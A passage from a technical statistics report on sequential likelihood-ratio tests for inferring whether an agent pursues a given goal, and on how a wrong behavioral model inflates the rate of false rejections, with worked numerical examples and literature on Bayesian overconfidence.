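# Error guarantees of sequential goal tests when the model of the agent's behavior is wrong

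## How a sequential goal test works and what it promises

A sequential goal test is a statistical procedure for judging from an agent's choices whether it pursues a particular goal. The agent may be a person, an animal, a robot or a computer program. An observer records the choices one at a time, updates a measure of the evidence against the goal hypothesis after each one, and stops when the measure reaches a preset threshold. The rule that turns a goal into probabilities of actions comes from inverse reinforcement learning, the study of how to infer rewards from behavior. The stopping rule and the error guarantee come from sequential analysis, which the statistician Abraham Wald founded in the 1940s. The guarantee is that if the goal hypothesis is true, the chance of ever rejecting it is no higher than a level the observer picks beforehand, such as one percent.

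The guarantee is a theorem, and one of its premises is that an agent with the goal chooses with exactly the probabilities that the rule assigns to that goal. An agent can have the goal and still violate this premise through haste, habit or bad planning, and then the theorem no longer applies.

### From a goal to action probabilities

A goal alone doesn't determine how probable each action is. An agent that wants to reach the exit of a maze may walk straight there, take a detour or turn the wrong way. To test whether an agent has a particular goal, an observer first writes the goal as a reward function, which gives a number to each outcome. The observer then adds a behavioral model, a rule that turns the reward function into a policy. The policy gives the probability of every action in every situation. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential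 Discounting* (2024) describes reward inference in general as inverting such a model. An algorithm starts with the policy, assumes how it depends on the reward, and computes the reward from it.

The usual link is the Boltzmann model, which *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (2023) traces to work by Luce in 1959. It gives action x in situation s the probability

P(x | s) = exp(β·Q(s, x)) / Σ exp(β·Q(s, y)),

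where the sum runs over all actions y available in s. Q(s, x) stands for the total reward, with later rewards discounted, that the agent can expect if it takes x now and acts optimally afterwards. Only differences in Q matter, because a constant added to every value cancels. The parameter β sets how strongly the agent favors the better actions. At β = 0 the choice is completely random, and as β grows without limit the policy approaches a deterministic choice of the best action, as *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes.

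*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) derives the exponentials by assuming a satisficing human, one who settles for a result that is good enough. Among the policies whose expected reward is within some tolerance of the best, it selects the one with the greatest entropy, which builds in the fewest further assumptions. This is a Boltzmann policy, and a looser tolerance means a smaller β. The derivation gives an observer who knows nothing else about the agent a good reason to start from the formula, but it is not evidence that any actual agent chooses that way.

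Researchers also apply the model to language models. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) values each of an agent's actions by the state it leads to, uses the Boltzmann formula to convert these values into action probabilities, and fits the values to the actions that the language model produced. A goal test instead starts with hypothesized rewards. From these, the observer computes the nominal policy, which is the set of action probabilities that the behavioral model assigns to the goal, and compares the agent's choices with it.

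The comparison needs a rival. Let G0 be the goal under test and G1 another goal, with nominal policies P0 and P1. After n choices x1, …, xn the likelihood ratio is the probability of those choices under P1 divided by their probability under P0:

L(n) = P1(x1)/P0(x1) × P1(x2)/P0(x2) × … × P1(xn)/P0(xn).

The statistic L starts at L(0) = 1, and large values are evidence against G0. If the situation changes from one choice to the next, each factor uses the two policies' probabilities in the situation where the agent made the corresponding choice.

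### Three actions and two goals

The rest of this report uses a small example in which an agent repeatedly chooses among actions a, b and c, and its choices don't affect the situations it faces later. Q is then the immediate reward plus a constant, which cancels when the policy is computed. With β = 1, the rewards in the table produce the two nominal policies.

| Action | Reward under G0 | P0 | Reward under G1 | P1 | Factor P1/P0 |
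|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 6.80 | 0.899 | 2.08 | 0.800 | 0.890 |
| b | 4.61 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.100 | 1 |
| c | 0 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.100 | 100 |

The exact rewards are ln 899, ln 100 and 0 for G0, and ln 8, 0 and 0 for G1. The exponentials for G0 are 899, 100 and 1, and dividing them by their sum, 1,000, gives P0. The exponentials for G1 are 8, 1 and 1, and dividing them by their sum, 10, gives P1. For a different β, the rewards are these values divided by β.

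Both goals rank a first. They differ over c, which is by far the worst action under G0 but equal to b under G1. So a choice of a is weak evidence for G0, a choice of b is no evidence either way, and a single choice of c multiplies the evidence against G0 by 100. It takes about forty choices of a to cancel one choice of c.

In a single repeated choice, every policy that gives each action a positive probability fits the Boltzmann formula for some rewards, such as the logarithms of its probabilities. The formula alone therefore rules out almost nothing here. The observer's model is restrictive because it specifies exact rewards and an exact β. An agent with the same rewards as G0 but a somewhat smaller β would have the same goal, yet it would pick c more often than once in a thousand choices.

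### When to stop

Wald's sequential probability ratio test, the SPRT, uses two thresholds. The observer goes on collecting choices while L(n) lies between them, rejects G0 when L(n) reaches the upper one, and accepts G0 when L(n) falls to the lower one. Write α for the tolerated chance of rejecting P0 when it is true, and δ for the tolerated chance of accepting P0 when P1 is true. (Statisticians usually write β for the second, but the Boltzmann formula has already taken that letter.) Wald's thresholds are

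(1 − δ)/α above and δ/(1 − α) below.

With both error rates at 0.01 they come to 99 and about 0.0101.

These thresholds are approximations. Wald derived them as if L(n) always landed exactly on a threshold, but in practice it jumps past, which statisticians call overshoot. Fischer and Ramdas (2024), in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot*, state that the two error rates together stay within α + δ and that the rate of false rejections alone stays within α/(1 − δ). Darwin and Kiefer (2022), in *On the Sequential Probability Ratio Test in Hidden Markov Models*, make the stronger claim that each error rate stays within its own target. The weaker guarantee is the one to rely on, since it allows for overshoot. With α = 0.01, its bound on false rejections is 0.0101 for δ = 0.01, a trivial difference from the target, and 0.0125 for δ = 0.2. Using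 1/α and δ as thresholds meets both targets but makes the test somewhat longer.

Stopping early lets a sequential test reach a decision with fewer observations on average. Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, compare the SPRT with a fixed-sample test on a coin that lands heads with probability either 0.5 or 0.6, allowing a five percent chance of each type of error. The best fixed-sample test needs 280 flips. In 10,000 simulated runs, the SPRT needed an average of 137.7 flips when the coin was fair and 139.3 when it was biased, even with the cautious thresholds 1/α and δ.

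Setting δ to zero removes the lower threshold and leaves a one-sided test, which stops only to reject, at the first n with L(n) ≥ 1/α. If the agent follows P1, the test stops after finitely many choices with probability one, which is why Herbert Robbins and others called such procedures tests of power one. If the agent follows P0, the test most probably never stops. *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives* (Saha and Ramdas, 2024) stresses that, unlike in Wald's design, the observer sets a single error rate and never accepts a hypothesis. This suits an observer who watches an agent indefinitely and wants an alarm. In the three-action example, α is 0.01, so the alarm goes off when L(n) reaches 100. A c on the first choice is enough to set it off, but a c after a single a is not, because it brings L(n) only to 89.

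Such tests are now described in terms of e-values. The null hypothesis is the claim that a test may reject, and an e-value is a nonnegative statistic whose expectation is at most one under every distribution in the null hypothesis. Ramdas and Wang explain it as a bet in which a skeptic pays one dollar and receives the e-value in dollars once the data are in. If the null hypothesis is true, the bet is fair at best, so a large payout is a reason to doubt the hypothesis. In a goal test, the skeptic reinvests everything at each choice, and L(n) is the skeptic's wealth.

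An e-process is a running measure of evidence that is an e-value at every stopping time, where a stopping time is any rule for quitting that uses only the choices made so far. The observer can therefore check the evidence after every choice and stop at any point without losing the guarantee. Ordinary p-values don't allow this. Ramdas and Wang point out that an experimenter who computes a p-value after each new observation, and stops at the first one below five percent, is certain under most typical conditions to eventually reject a true hypothesis.

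### Why the error stays below alpha

The proof that L(n) qualifies takes one line of algebra. Suppose the agent draws its next action from P0, whatever happened before. The expected value of the next factor is then

P0(a)·P1(a)/P0(a) + P0(b)·P1(b)/P0(b) + P0(c)·P1(c)/P0(c) = P1(a) + P1(b) + P1(c) = 1.

The three terms are 0.800, 0.100 and 0.100, which sum to 1. On average, the next factor therefore leaves the evidence unchanged, which makes L(n) a martingale. Since L(0) = 1, L(n) has expectation 1 for every n. No denominator is ever zero, because a Boltzmann policy with finite rewards and finite β gives every action a positive probability.

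**The proof uses the assumption that the agent draws its actions from P0 in only one place, the weights in front of the fractions.** These weights must be the probabilities with which the agent really takes each action, while the denominators come from the observer's formula. Under the assumption, the two are equal and cancel. If they differ, the sum need not be one and can be larger.

Variation in the agent's situation does not by itself invalidate the error guarantee. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026), a paper on a different statistical problem, gives the argument in the form that a goal test needs. Its ratio compares two conditional distributions and has an expected value of one, given the present circumstances and everything observed before. But the argument then requires the agent to follow P0 in each situation that arises, which is a stronger premise.

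From expectation one to an error rate is a short step, which the mathematician Jean Ville took in 1939, according to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022). Ville's inequality bounds the chance that the evidence ever gets as high as 1/α:

P0( L(n) ≥ 1/α for some n ) ≤ α.

To see why, suppose the observer stops at the first rejection or at choice number N, whichever comes first. The expectation of L is still one then, because the decision to stop uses only the past and each further choice would have left the expectation unchanged. L is never negative, and it is at least 1/α whenever the test has rejected, so its expectation is at least 1/α times the probability of rejection by choice N. That probability is therefore at most α. This bound holds for every N, so it also holds for a test that runs forever.

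*Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* calls the bound "quite tight" in practice and treats overshoot as a minor effect. The three-action example is an exception because its evidence moves in jumps of a factor of 100. An agent that follows P0 can trigger a rejection by choosing c before it has ever chosen a, by choosing c twice with no more than 39 choices of a before the second, or by rarer combinations of the same kind. The total probability of these cases is about 0.0021, which is about a fifth of the promised one percent.

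In the same example, if G0 is false and the agent follows P1, the logarithm of L(n) grows by 0.367 per choice on average. This growth rate is the KL divergence of P1 from P0, the expected log ratio of P1 to P0 under P1. For independent choices, Ramdas and Wang prove that no other e-process for P0 grows faster against P1. *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing* (Clerico, Wegel and colleagues, 2026) gives the time to rejection for small α as roughly ln(1/α) divided by the growth rate, which is 12.5 choices here. A direct calculation gives about 19. Overshoot again explains the gap, because the test usually rejects only after a second c, which takes L(n) well above 100.

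### What a rejection denies

The null hypothesis in Ville's inequality is a single distribution, P0. Ramdas and Wang call such a hypothesis simple, and one that contains several distributions composite. The goal hypothesis is composite. It holds that the agent pursues G0, whatever its exact policy, and many policies are compatible with that. When a test rejects, a reader may take it to deny either of two claims:

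- The agent acts according to P0.
- The agent pursues G0.

The theorem limits false denials of the first claim only. Extending the limit to the second claim requires assuming that an agent that pursues G0 acts according to P0. That assumption is the behavioral model, and the choices under test do not establish it.

R is the actual policy, the probabilities with which the agent acts. The behavioral model is misspecified when R equals none of its nominal policies. The first claim, about the policy, is then false, but the second, about the goal, may well be true. If the second is true, a rejection is correct about the policy and mistaken about the goal. The test therefore has two error rates for a true goal. The nominal error rate is the chance of rejection under P0, which is at most α. The actual error rate is the chance of rejection under R, which Ville's inequality for P0 does not bound.

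*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* describes such an agent in a maze with two goals that carry different rewards. Three paths through the maze fit no optimal policy, whatever the rewards, but a model of an agent that can look only a limited number of positions ahead explains them. The agent wants the reward but plans badly. Adding Boltzmann noise to an optimal plan doesn't capture this, because noise scatters choices around the best action, while a short horizon pushes them the same way each time. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues more generally that noisy rationality cannot account for all the ways people fail to act optimally.

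*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) concludes that if the Boltzmann model cannot explain human behavior when the reward is known, nobody can infer the correct reward from behavior alone. That is too strong for a test between two goals. A wrong model may still favor the right goal, for instance when the two goals recommend very different actions and the agent departs only slightly from the nominal policy for its goal. But the paper's argument does suggest the right check, which is to give an agent a known goal and see whether its choices match the nominal policy.

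L(n) is an e-value for the hypothesis that contains only P0. It would be an e-value for the goal hypothesis only if its expectation were at most one under every policy that an agent with goal G0 might follow. Saha and Ramdas achieve part of this by enlarging the null hypothesis to a neighborhood of P0 and replacing L(n) with a different statistic.

Ordinary statistical practice makes it easy to miss the difference between the two claims. By the textbook definition, rejecting P0 is not an error when R differs from P0, because the null hypothesis is false. Simulations do not reveal the problem either if they draw the agent's choices from P0. Such a simulation of the three-action test would give a false rejection rate of about 0.2 percent, below the promised one percent, however badly P0 described the agents that actually pursue G0.

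## How a true goal comes to be rejected with confidence

An agent may pursue G0 and still act on a policy R that differs from P0. The test keeps running on such an agent, and what happens to the likelihood ratio L(n) depends on how R compares with both nominal policies. Suppose the agent draws each choice independently from R. The logarithm of L(n) is then a sum of independent terms, one per choice, and by the law of large numbers it rises or falls in the long run at the average size of a term. This average is the drift:

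drift = Σ R(x)·ln[P1(x)/P0(x)].

The sum runs over all actions x. Adding and subtracting ln R(x) inside each term gives a more useful form,

drift = KL(R, P0) − KL(R, P1),

where KL(R, P0) is the KL divergence of R from P0, the expected log ratio of R to P0 under R. A positive drift means that R is nearer to P1 than to P0. L(n) then grows without limit, and the one-sided test rejects G0 with probability one. A negative drift means that R is nearer to P0, and L(n) falls toward zero in the long run, though it may cross the rejection threshold on the way.

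This formula contains the agent's policy but not its goal. If the agent's situation varies, the drift is an average over the situations it meets, and the same reasoning applies as long as that average converges.

### One percent of slips

Suppose the agent in the three-action example pursues G0 and follows P0, except that at each choice it has a small probability of taking action c by mistake. Each such mistake multiplies L(n) by 100.

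With slips in 1 percent of choices, the mean likelihood ratio per choice is

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.99.

The proof of the error guarantee requires this number to be at most 1. After ten choices, the expectation of L(n) is 1.99 to the tenth power, about 974, so Ville's inequality no longer gives a useful limit on the probability of a false rejection.

A mean above 1 does not imply that the evidence against G0 tends to grow, because a few runs with enormous ratios can produce it. The drift tells us what happens in a typical run. Under P0 it is −0.100 per choice, and a slip contributes ln 100, about 4.605, so at slip rate s the drift is

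−0.100·(1 − s) + 4.605·s.

At 1 percent this is −0.053. It reaches zero at a slip rate of 2.13 percent and is positive beyond that.

So an agent that does what P0 prescribes in 97 choices out of 100 can end up on the wrong side. The reason is that P0 makes c so improbable. For slips onto an action x that is likelier under P1 than under P0, the drift changes sign at

s = KL(P0, P1) / (KL(P0, P1) + ln[P1(x)/P0(x)]).

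If P0 gave c a probability of one in a million instead of one in a thousand, and gave the difference to a, the turning point would drop from 2.13 to 0.91 percent. The lower the probability a nominal policy gives an action, the fewer slips to that action the test can tolerate.

Slips onto b, by contrast, leave L(n) unchanged, so the mean ratio per choice stays at exactly 1 however many there are, and the one percent guarantee still holds. This is true even for an agent that slips onto b half the time, although by most standards it departs from P0 far more than an agent that slips onto c in 3 percent of its choices. The guarantee depends on whether the departures fall on actions that P1 makes much more likely than P0 does.

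A smaller β than the observer assumed is enough to produce such departures, even if the agent has no special habit. With the rewards of G0 unchanged, the drift turns positive once β falls below about 0.54. At β = 0.5, the agent takes c in 2.4 percent of its choices and the drift is +0.027. In this case the observer has the right goal and the right kind of model, but assumes a β twice the true value.

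### The actual error while the drift is negative

When the drift is negative, the test's error probability can still be bounded, but the bound is weaker than α. It follows from an identity that Wald proved for sums of independent random terms, which applies to any policy R if one raises the likelihood ratio to the right power.

Look for a number h above zero that satisfies

E_R[(P1/P0)^h] = 1,

where E_R is the expected value when the agent draws its action from R. To see that such an h exists, treat the left side as a function of h. It equals 1 at h = 0, where its slope is the drift, so it starts by falling. It is convex, and it eventually rises without limit because at least one action the agent can take has a ratio above 1. It therefore crosses 1 exactly once more, and the crossing point is h.

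Now L(n)^h has an expectation of 1 at every n under R, just as L(n) has under P0. L(n) reaches 1/α exactly when L(n)^h reaches (1/α)^h, so Ville's argument gives

R( L(n) ≥ 1/α for some n ) ≤ α^h.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Discrete Stochastic Processes* (2011) derives the same bound from Wald's identity and notes that it holds with any lower threshold or none, so the bound covers both the SPRT and the one-sided test.

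If R equals P0, then h is 1 and the bound is again α. If the mean ratio per choice is above 1, h is below 1 and the bound is weaker than α. Slips onto a would raise h above 1, and the bound would then be stricter than α.

For slips onto c in 1 percent of choices, the equation is

0.890·(0.890)^h + 0.099 + 0.011·(100)^h = 1,

and its solution is h ≈ 0.276. (The first 0.890 is the probability that the agent takes a, and the second is the ratio P1/P0 for a. That they agree to three digits is a coincidence.) With α = 0.01, the bound α^h is 0.28. A nominal one percent has become a guarantee of at most 28 percent.

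The same identity also gives a lower limit on the error rate. L(n) is below 100 just before a rejection, and one choice multiplies it by at most 100, so it is below 10,000 at rejection. For L(n)^h to average 1, the probability of rejection must be at least 10,000 to the power −h, about 7.9 percent. The actual error rate therefore lies between 7.9 and 28 percent.

In this example, with a threshold of 100, the test rejects exactly when the agent takes c while L(n) is at least 1. Adding up the probabilities of the ways this can happen gives a more precise figure for the chance of rejection, about 18 percent. The table lists the chance for other slip rates.

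| Slips onto c | Drift per choice | h | Bound α^h | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | −0.100 | 1 | 1% | 0.2% |
| 0.5% | −0.077 | 0.480 | 11% | 4.8% |
| 1% | −0.053 | 0.276 | 28% | 18% |
| 2% | −0.006 | 0.026 | 89% | 85% |
| 3% | +0.041 | none | none | 100% |

When the agent slips in one choice out of 200, the error is already nearly five times the promised level. Boroumand and Guillén i Fàbregas (2021), in *Mismatched Binary Hypothesis Testing*, find a similar sensitivity in likelihood ratio tests with a fixed number of observations. They let the true distribution lie anywhere within a small radius r of the nominal one, measured by KL divergence or a related quantity. In the worst case, the rate at which the error falls as observations accumulate drops by an amount proportional to the square root of r. Because a square root has infinite slope at zero, a given increase in r lowers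 the rate most when r is near zero.

As long as the drift is negative, an observer can restore the lost protection with a stricter α, but rejection then takes longer. At a slip rate of 1 percent, bringing the bound down to one percent requires α^0.276 = 0.01, or an α of about 6 in 100 million. The rejection threshold rises from 100 to about 17 million. If the agent really follows P1, the approximate time to rejection rises from 12.5 choices to about 45. That delay may be acceptable, but the observer can only compute it with some limit on the slip rate, which the test does not provide.

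### Once the drift is positive

At a slip rate of 3 percent, R assigns probabilities 0.872, 0.097 and 0.031 to a, b and c. Its KL divergence is 0.077 from P0 and 0.036 from P1, and the drift is the first minus the second, +0.041.

This agent counts as nearer to P1 because a likelihood ratio compares probabilities by factors. The agent takes c in 3 percent of its choices, where P0 predicts 0.1 percent and P1 predicts 10 percent. It therefore takes c 31 times as often as P0 predicts and about a third as often as P1 predicts. By total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability of any one event, R is instead nearer to P0.

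After 1,000 choices, the log-likelihood ratio averages 41, with a standard deviation of about 26. This average corresponds to a likelihood ratio above 10^17 against the agent's actual goal, G0. Roughly 6 percent of runs still favor G0 at that point, but their share shrinks toward zero as the choices accumulate. More data normally protects against chance errors, but it makes this error worse because the error comes from the wrong model of the agent's behavior.

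A stricter α doesn't prevent the false rejection either. The logarithm of L(n) climbs by 0.041 per choice on average, so it eventually passes any finite threshold. With α at one percent, the average time to rejection is between 113 and 225 choices, depending on the overshoot. Lowering α to one in a million moves this to between 338 and 451. The observer still rejects the true goal, about two hundred choices later, and now reports an error rate of at most one in a million.

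Wald's SPRT also has a lower threshold, so it might accept G0 before the drift carries L(n) to the upper one. But Boroumand and Guillén i Fàbregas prove that if the drift under the actual distribution has the wrong sign, the probability of error tends to one as both thresholds move outward. This happens because, with a positive drift, log L(n) dips only a finite amount below its starting point before it climbs for good. If the lower threshold is far enough away, log L(n) is very unlikely to reach it before the upper one.

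One can put numbers on this for the agent with 3 percent slips. The argument behind α^h works in the other direction too, and gives a chance of at most δ^0.152 that L(n) ever falls to a lower threshold δ. The SPRT ends with probability one, so every run that does not accept G0 rejects it:

| Lower threshold δ | Chance of accepting the true goal | Chance of rejecting it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | at most 50% | at least 50% |
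| 0.0001 | at most 25% | at least 75% |
| 10^−8 | at most 6% | at least 94% |

These limits hold for every α. When the model is correct, requiring stronger evidence before deciding reduces both kinds of error. Past the turning point, it raises the rate of wrong rejections, because over a longer test the drift outweighs chance variation in the first few choices.

### Bayesian posteriors under a wrong model

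The same arithmetic applies to a Bayesian observer, who starts with prior probabilities for the goals and updates them. If G0 and G1 begin with equal probability, the posterior probability of G0 after n choices is 1/(1 + L(n)), so a likelihood ratio of 100 against G0 gives it a posterior just under one percent. As L(n) goes to infinity, the posterior of G0 goes to zero, even if G0 is the true goal.

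Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions, as data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on a set of parameter values he called the asymptotic carrier, even if the true distribution lies outside the model. *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017) describes this set as the parameter values whose distributions have the smallest KL divergence from the true one. The set holds only the true value when the model is correct but may hold several values when it is wrong, and Berk gives an example in which the posterior never settles on a fixed division of probability among them. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* extends the result to models with infinitely many parameters, where the posterior again gathers near the points of smallest KL divergence.

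For two fixed policies, Berk's theorem adds little to the law of large numbers. It matters when an observer compares many candidate rewards and values of β, hoping the posterior will concentrate on the true goal. The theorem guarantees only that the posterior concentrates on the candidate nearest to R in KL divergence, and that candidate may have a different goal.

Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, give examples in which the usual assumption, that the prior gives weight to the surroundings of the nearest distribution, is not enough to make the posterior concentrate there. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found a failure in a very ordinary setting, fitting linear regressions that assume a constant noise level to data in which the noise level varied. As the sample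 grew, the posterior put its mass on increasingly poor models with ever more parameters. An observer with a large family of goal models can therefore do worse than the drift formula predicts, since the formula guarantees that the nearer of two policies wins.

### Two wrong models and a confident verdict

The drift can also be zero or close to it, when both nominal policies are about equally far from R. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, show that the posterior then tends to move close to 0 or 1 rather than stay near one half.

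Their simplest case is a fair coin. The observer compares two wrong models, one with a 0.4 probability of heads and one with 0.6, and gives them equal prior probability. By symmetry the tosses carry no information about which model is better. The posterior depends only on the surplus of heads over tails, and each extra head multiplies the odds by 1.5, so a surplus of 12 either way is enough for a posterior above 99 percent. In a long series of tosses, surpluses of that size are routine:

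| Tosses | Share of datasets with a posterior between 1% and 99% |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 27.2% |
| 10,000 | 8.8% |
| 100,000 | 2.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9% |

After a million tosses, the observer is almost always nearly certain of one of the two models, and favors each model half the time.

In Yang and Zhu's next case, the coin is still fair, but one model is slightly better than the other. The models give heads probabilities of 0.42 and 0.6. The first is less wrong, so its posterior must eventually approach 1. After 1,000 tosses, though, the worse model has a posterior above 99 percent in 14.8 percent of datasets. The chance of this result exceeds one percent at every sample size from 36 to 11,611 tosses. They write that the method "becomes overconfident before it becomes reliable." This problem arises only when the models err in opposite directions. When Yang and Zhu compared 0.4 with 0.42,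 the better model dominated.

Yang and Zhu fix the number of tosses in advance. An observer who checks after every toss and stops at the first strong verdict does much worse. For the same coin and the same two models, the equation for h gives 0.112, and the chance that the odds in favor of the worse model ever reach 99 to 1 is between 57 and 60 percent. The agent with 2 percent slips has the same problem. R is still nearer to P0, so the drift is negative and L(n) would go to zero with unlimited data, but about 85 percent of the time the test stops and rejects the true goal before that happens.

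The problem that led Yang and Zhu to this analysis has the same structure as goal testing. Biologists use DNA sequences to infer the family tree of a group of species. To compute the probability of the sequences, they need both a tree and a model of how DNA changes along its branches. The model is an auxiliary assumption, known to be simplified. In a goal test, the goal corresponds to the tree, and the model of the agent's behavior corresponds to the model of DNA change.

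Biologists had noticed for years that the Bayesian method gave suspiciously high probabilities for evolutionary trees. The first such calculation, for five species of great apes, gave its tree a probability of 0.9999 from 739 DNA sites. Most of the probabilities researchers get are now 100 percent, so they commonly print only the lower ones. Some of these results must be wrong, because researchers get conflicting trees, each with very strong support, when they change the model of DNA evolution or the choice of species.

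To reproduce the effect, Yang and Zhu simulated sequences for four species from a known tree, with some sites changing faster than others, and analyzed them with a model that assumes the same rate at every site. With 10,000 sites, the true tree got a posterior below one percent in 25.0 percent of the datasets, and a single wrong tree got a posterior above 99 percent in 16.6 percent. With 1,000 sites, the figures were 8.3 and 3.8 percent. Ten times as much data therefore tripled how often the method rejected the true tree, even though that tree was the least wrong candidate and the method would have favored it with enough sites.

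Evidence from real data is weaker than evidence from simulations, because the right answer is not known, but it supports the same conclusion. *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2020) documents the pattern in two prominent applications, one in economics and one in neuroscience. Posterior probabilities often concentrate on a single model while other measures of fit and forecasting ability do not strongly favor any one model, and a moderate change in the data can move nearly all the probability to a different model.

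Leaving some parameters free does not remove the problem. Yang and Zhu also compare two models of a bell-shaped distribution that estimate the mean from the data but assume the wrong variance, one too large and one too small. With 100 observations, the worse model gets a posterior above 99 percent in 5.0 percent of datasets. Both models fit the mean well, but neither can correct its variance, which is held fixed. An observer who fits β to an agent's choices but leaves out, say, a short planning horizon faces a similar problem.

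One can reply that the fault lies with the observer rather than the method. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each listed model on the assumption that one of them is true, so an observer who lists only false models has asked a bad question. Yang and Zhu take this view seriously and call it "user error". They answer that biologists have spent three decades building more detailed models of DNA change and still get the spurious certainty, and that extreme sensitivity to the assumed model is undesirable in any method of inference. I think the reply describes Bayes' rule correctly, but it doesn't help the observer of an agent, who has to choose among goals with whatever policies are available.

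### How long the test runs, and why it gives no warning

A wrong model also changes how many choices the test needs. Boroumand and Guillén i Fàbregas show that for strict thresholds the expected number of choices is the logarithm of the threshold, divided by the size of the drift. In the example, slips in 1 percent of choices change the drift from −0.100 to −0.053, which nearly doubles the number of choices the SPRT needs to accept G0.

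*Fading Boundaries* (Fauß and Poor, 2020) illustrates this with a test of whether a coin lands heads with probability 0.8 or 0.2, with an error rate of about one in 10,000 for each hypothesis. When either hypothesis is true, the SPRT needs on average about a third as many flips as a fixed-length test with comparable error rates. When the coin is fair, it needs about four more flips than the fixed-length test, and roughly 5 percent of runs take more than 65 flips. The extra flips don't help, because the two verdicts are equally likely when the coin is fair.

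Fauß and Poor argue that sequential tests provide no reliable indicator of model mismatch. A fixed-length test can end with its statistic barely past the threshold or far beyond it, and the margin gives some information about how far to trust the result. The SPRT stops as soon as its statistic crosses a threshold, so the statistic always ends close to that threshold. The only remaining clue is the number of observations. A long run might alert the observer that something is wrong, but Fauß and Poor consider the number of observations much less informative than a p-value.

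The three-action example supports these claims. With 3 percent slips, L(n) grows about nine times more slowly than it would if the agent followed P1, so a rejection typically comes late. But the test sometimes takes a long time when the agent follows P1 as well, and an agent with slips can take c on its first choice and trigger a rejection at once. A single stopping time is therefore seldom enough to tell whether the agent follows P1 or is slipping.

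Wald proposed stopping the test after a maximum number of observations, which Fauß and Poor call an excellent choice in practice. Jack Kiefer and Lionel Weiss later looked for the test that minimizes the longest expected run. Both ideas address delay. A cap on the number of choices also gives a positive drift less time to act, but it doesn't change the drift's sign, so the test still tends to favor the wrong goal.

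The choices contain evidence that both policies are wrong, but the likelihood ratio doesn't show it. After 1,000 choices, the agent with 3 percent slips has taken c about 31 times. P0 predicts one such choice and P1 predicts 100, so 31 is extremely improbable under either. L(n) shows only that the counts are less improbable under P1. An observer who checked each policy against the counts separately would reject both. Yang and Zhu make the same point about a test that the statistician David Cox proposed in 1961, which takes each model in turn as the null hypothesis and should reject both when two distinct models are equally wrong.

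## The case for keeping the likelihood and improving the behavioral model

The test in the last section rejected a true goal because P0 did not describe the agent, so the most direct remedy is a better P0. If the agent pursues G0 and slips onto c in 3 percent of its choices, an observer who knows about the slips can build them into both nominal policies. P0 then gives a, b and c the probabilities 0.872, 0.097 and 0.031, which is the agent's actual policy, and P1 gives them 0.776, 0.097 and 0.127. A choice of c now multiplies the evidence against G0 by 4.1 instead of 100, and Ville's inequality again keeps the chance of a false rejection below one percent.

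The correction makes the test slower. If the agent pursues G1, the evidence grows by 0.089 per choice rather than 0.367, so a rejection takes roughly 52 choices instead of 12.5. But no other e-process for the corrected P0 would grow faster. The main argument for keeping the likelihood is that it uses all the evidence in the choices. A method that limits or ignores some of that evidence to protect against a wrong model is slower even when the model is right.

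With a good behavioral model, an agent's biases can also serve as evidence about its reward. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives a simple example with two actions, one worth nothing and one with a positive reward of unknown size. A perfectly rational agent always takes the second action, however large the reward is, so its choices give no information about the size. A Boltzmann agent takes that action more often when the reward is larger, so the size can be inferred from how often it does.

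They found the same effect in a driving simulation with four candidate rewards, which differed in how much weight they gave to speed. A car that planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way under all four, and its trajectories supplied only 0.004 of the 1.386 nats of information needed to identify the reward. A car that planned three steps ahead supplied 0.696 nats, because it left the road to overtake when the reward gave enough weight to speed. However, the inference procedure used the car's exact planning horizon, and an observer of a real agent seldom has a model that accurate.

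### A bound on the error of the inferred reward

How good does the model have to be? The most favorable answer comes from Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. Their observer estimates a reward instead of testing one. The reward depends on a parameter θ, which may be one number or several, and the observer picks the value θ̃ that makes the observed actions most probable under the assumed model. If θ* is the true value, their theorem states that

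expected |θ̃ − θ*|² ≤ (2/k) · average KL(R, Pθ*),

where Pθ* is the nominal policy for the true reward, and the average runs over the situations the agent meets. The squared error therefore grows at most linearly with the error of the behavioral model. The error itself follows a square root, so a model with a hundredth of the KL divergence lowers the limit on the error by a factor of ten.

The theorem assumes that the data single out a unique θ* and that every action's probability is strongly log-concave in θ, meaning that its logarithm curves downward at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature k. The likelihood then has a single peak, and k measures how sharp it is. Roughly, an action that becomes less attractive as θ rises must not become attractive again at higher values. Hong and colleagues give a small grid world that violates this condition, because moving up is optimal when θ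 is below 4 or above 6 but not in between.

With unlimited data, the bound follows in three steps:

1. The estimate θ̃ is the value that minimizes KL(R, Pθ).
2. Because of the curvature, moving from θ̃ to θ* raises this divergence by at least (k/2)·|θ̃ − θ*|².
3. The rise equals KL(R, Pθ*) − KL(R, Pθ̃), which is at most KL(R, Pθ*).

This argument needs log-concavity only for the assumed model. The published proof is longer and has a gap, because it uses an average over actions chosen under θ* as if it were a KL divergence at θ̃. The bound still holds when data are unlimited.

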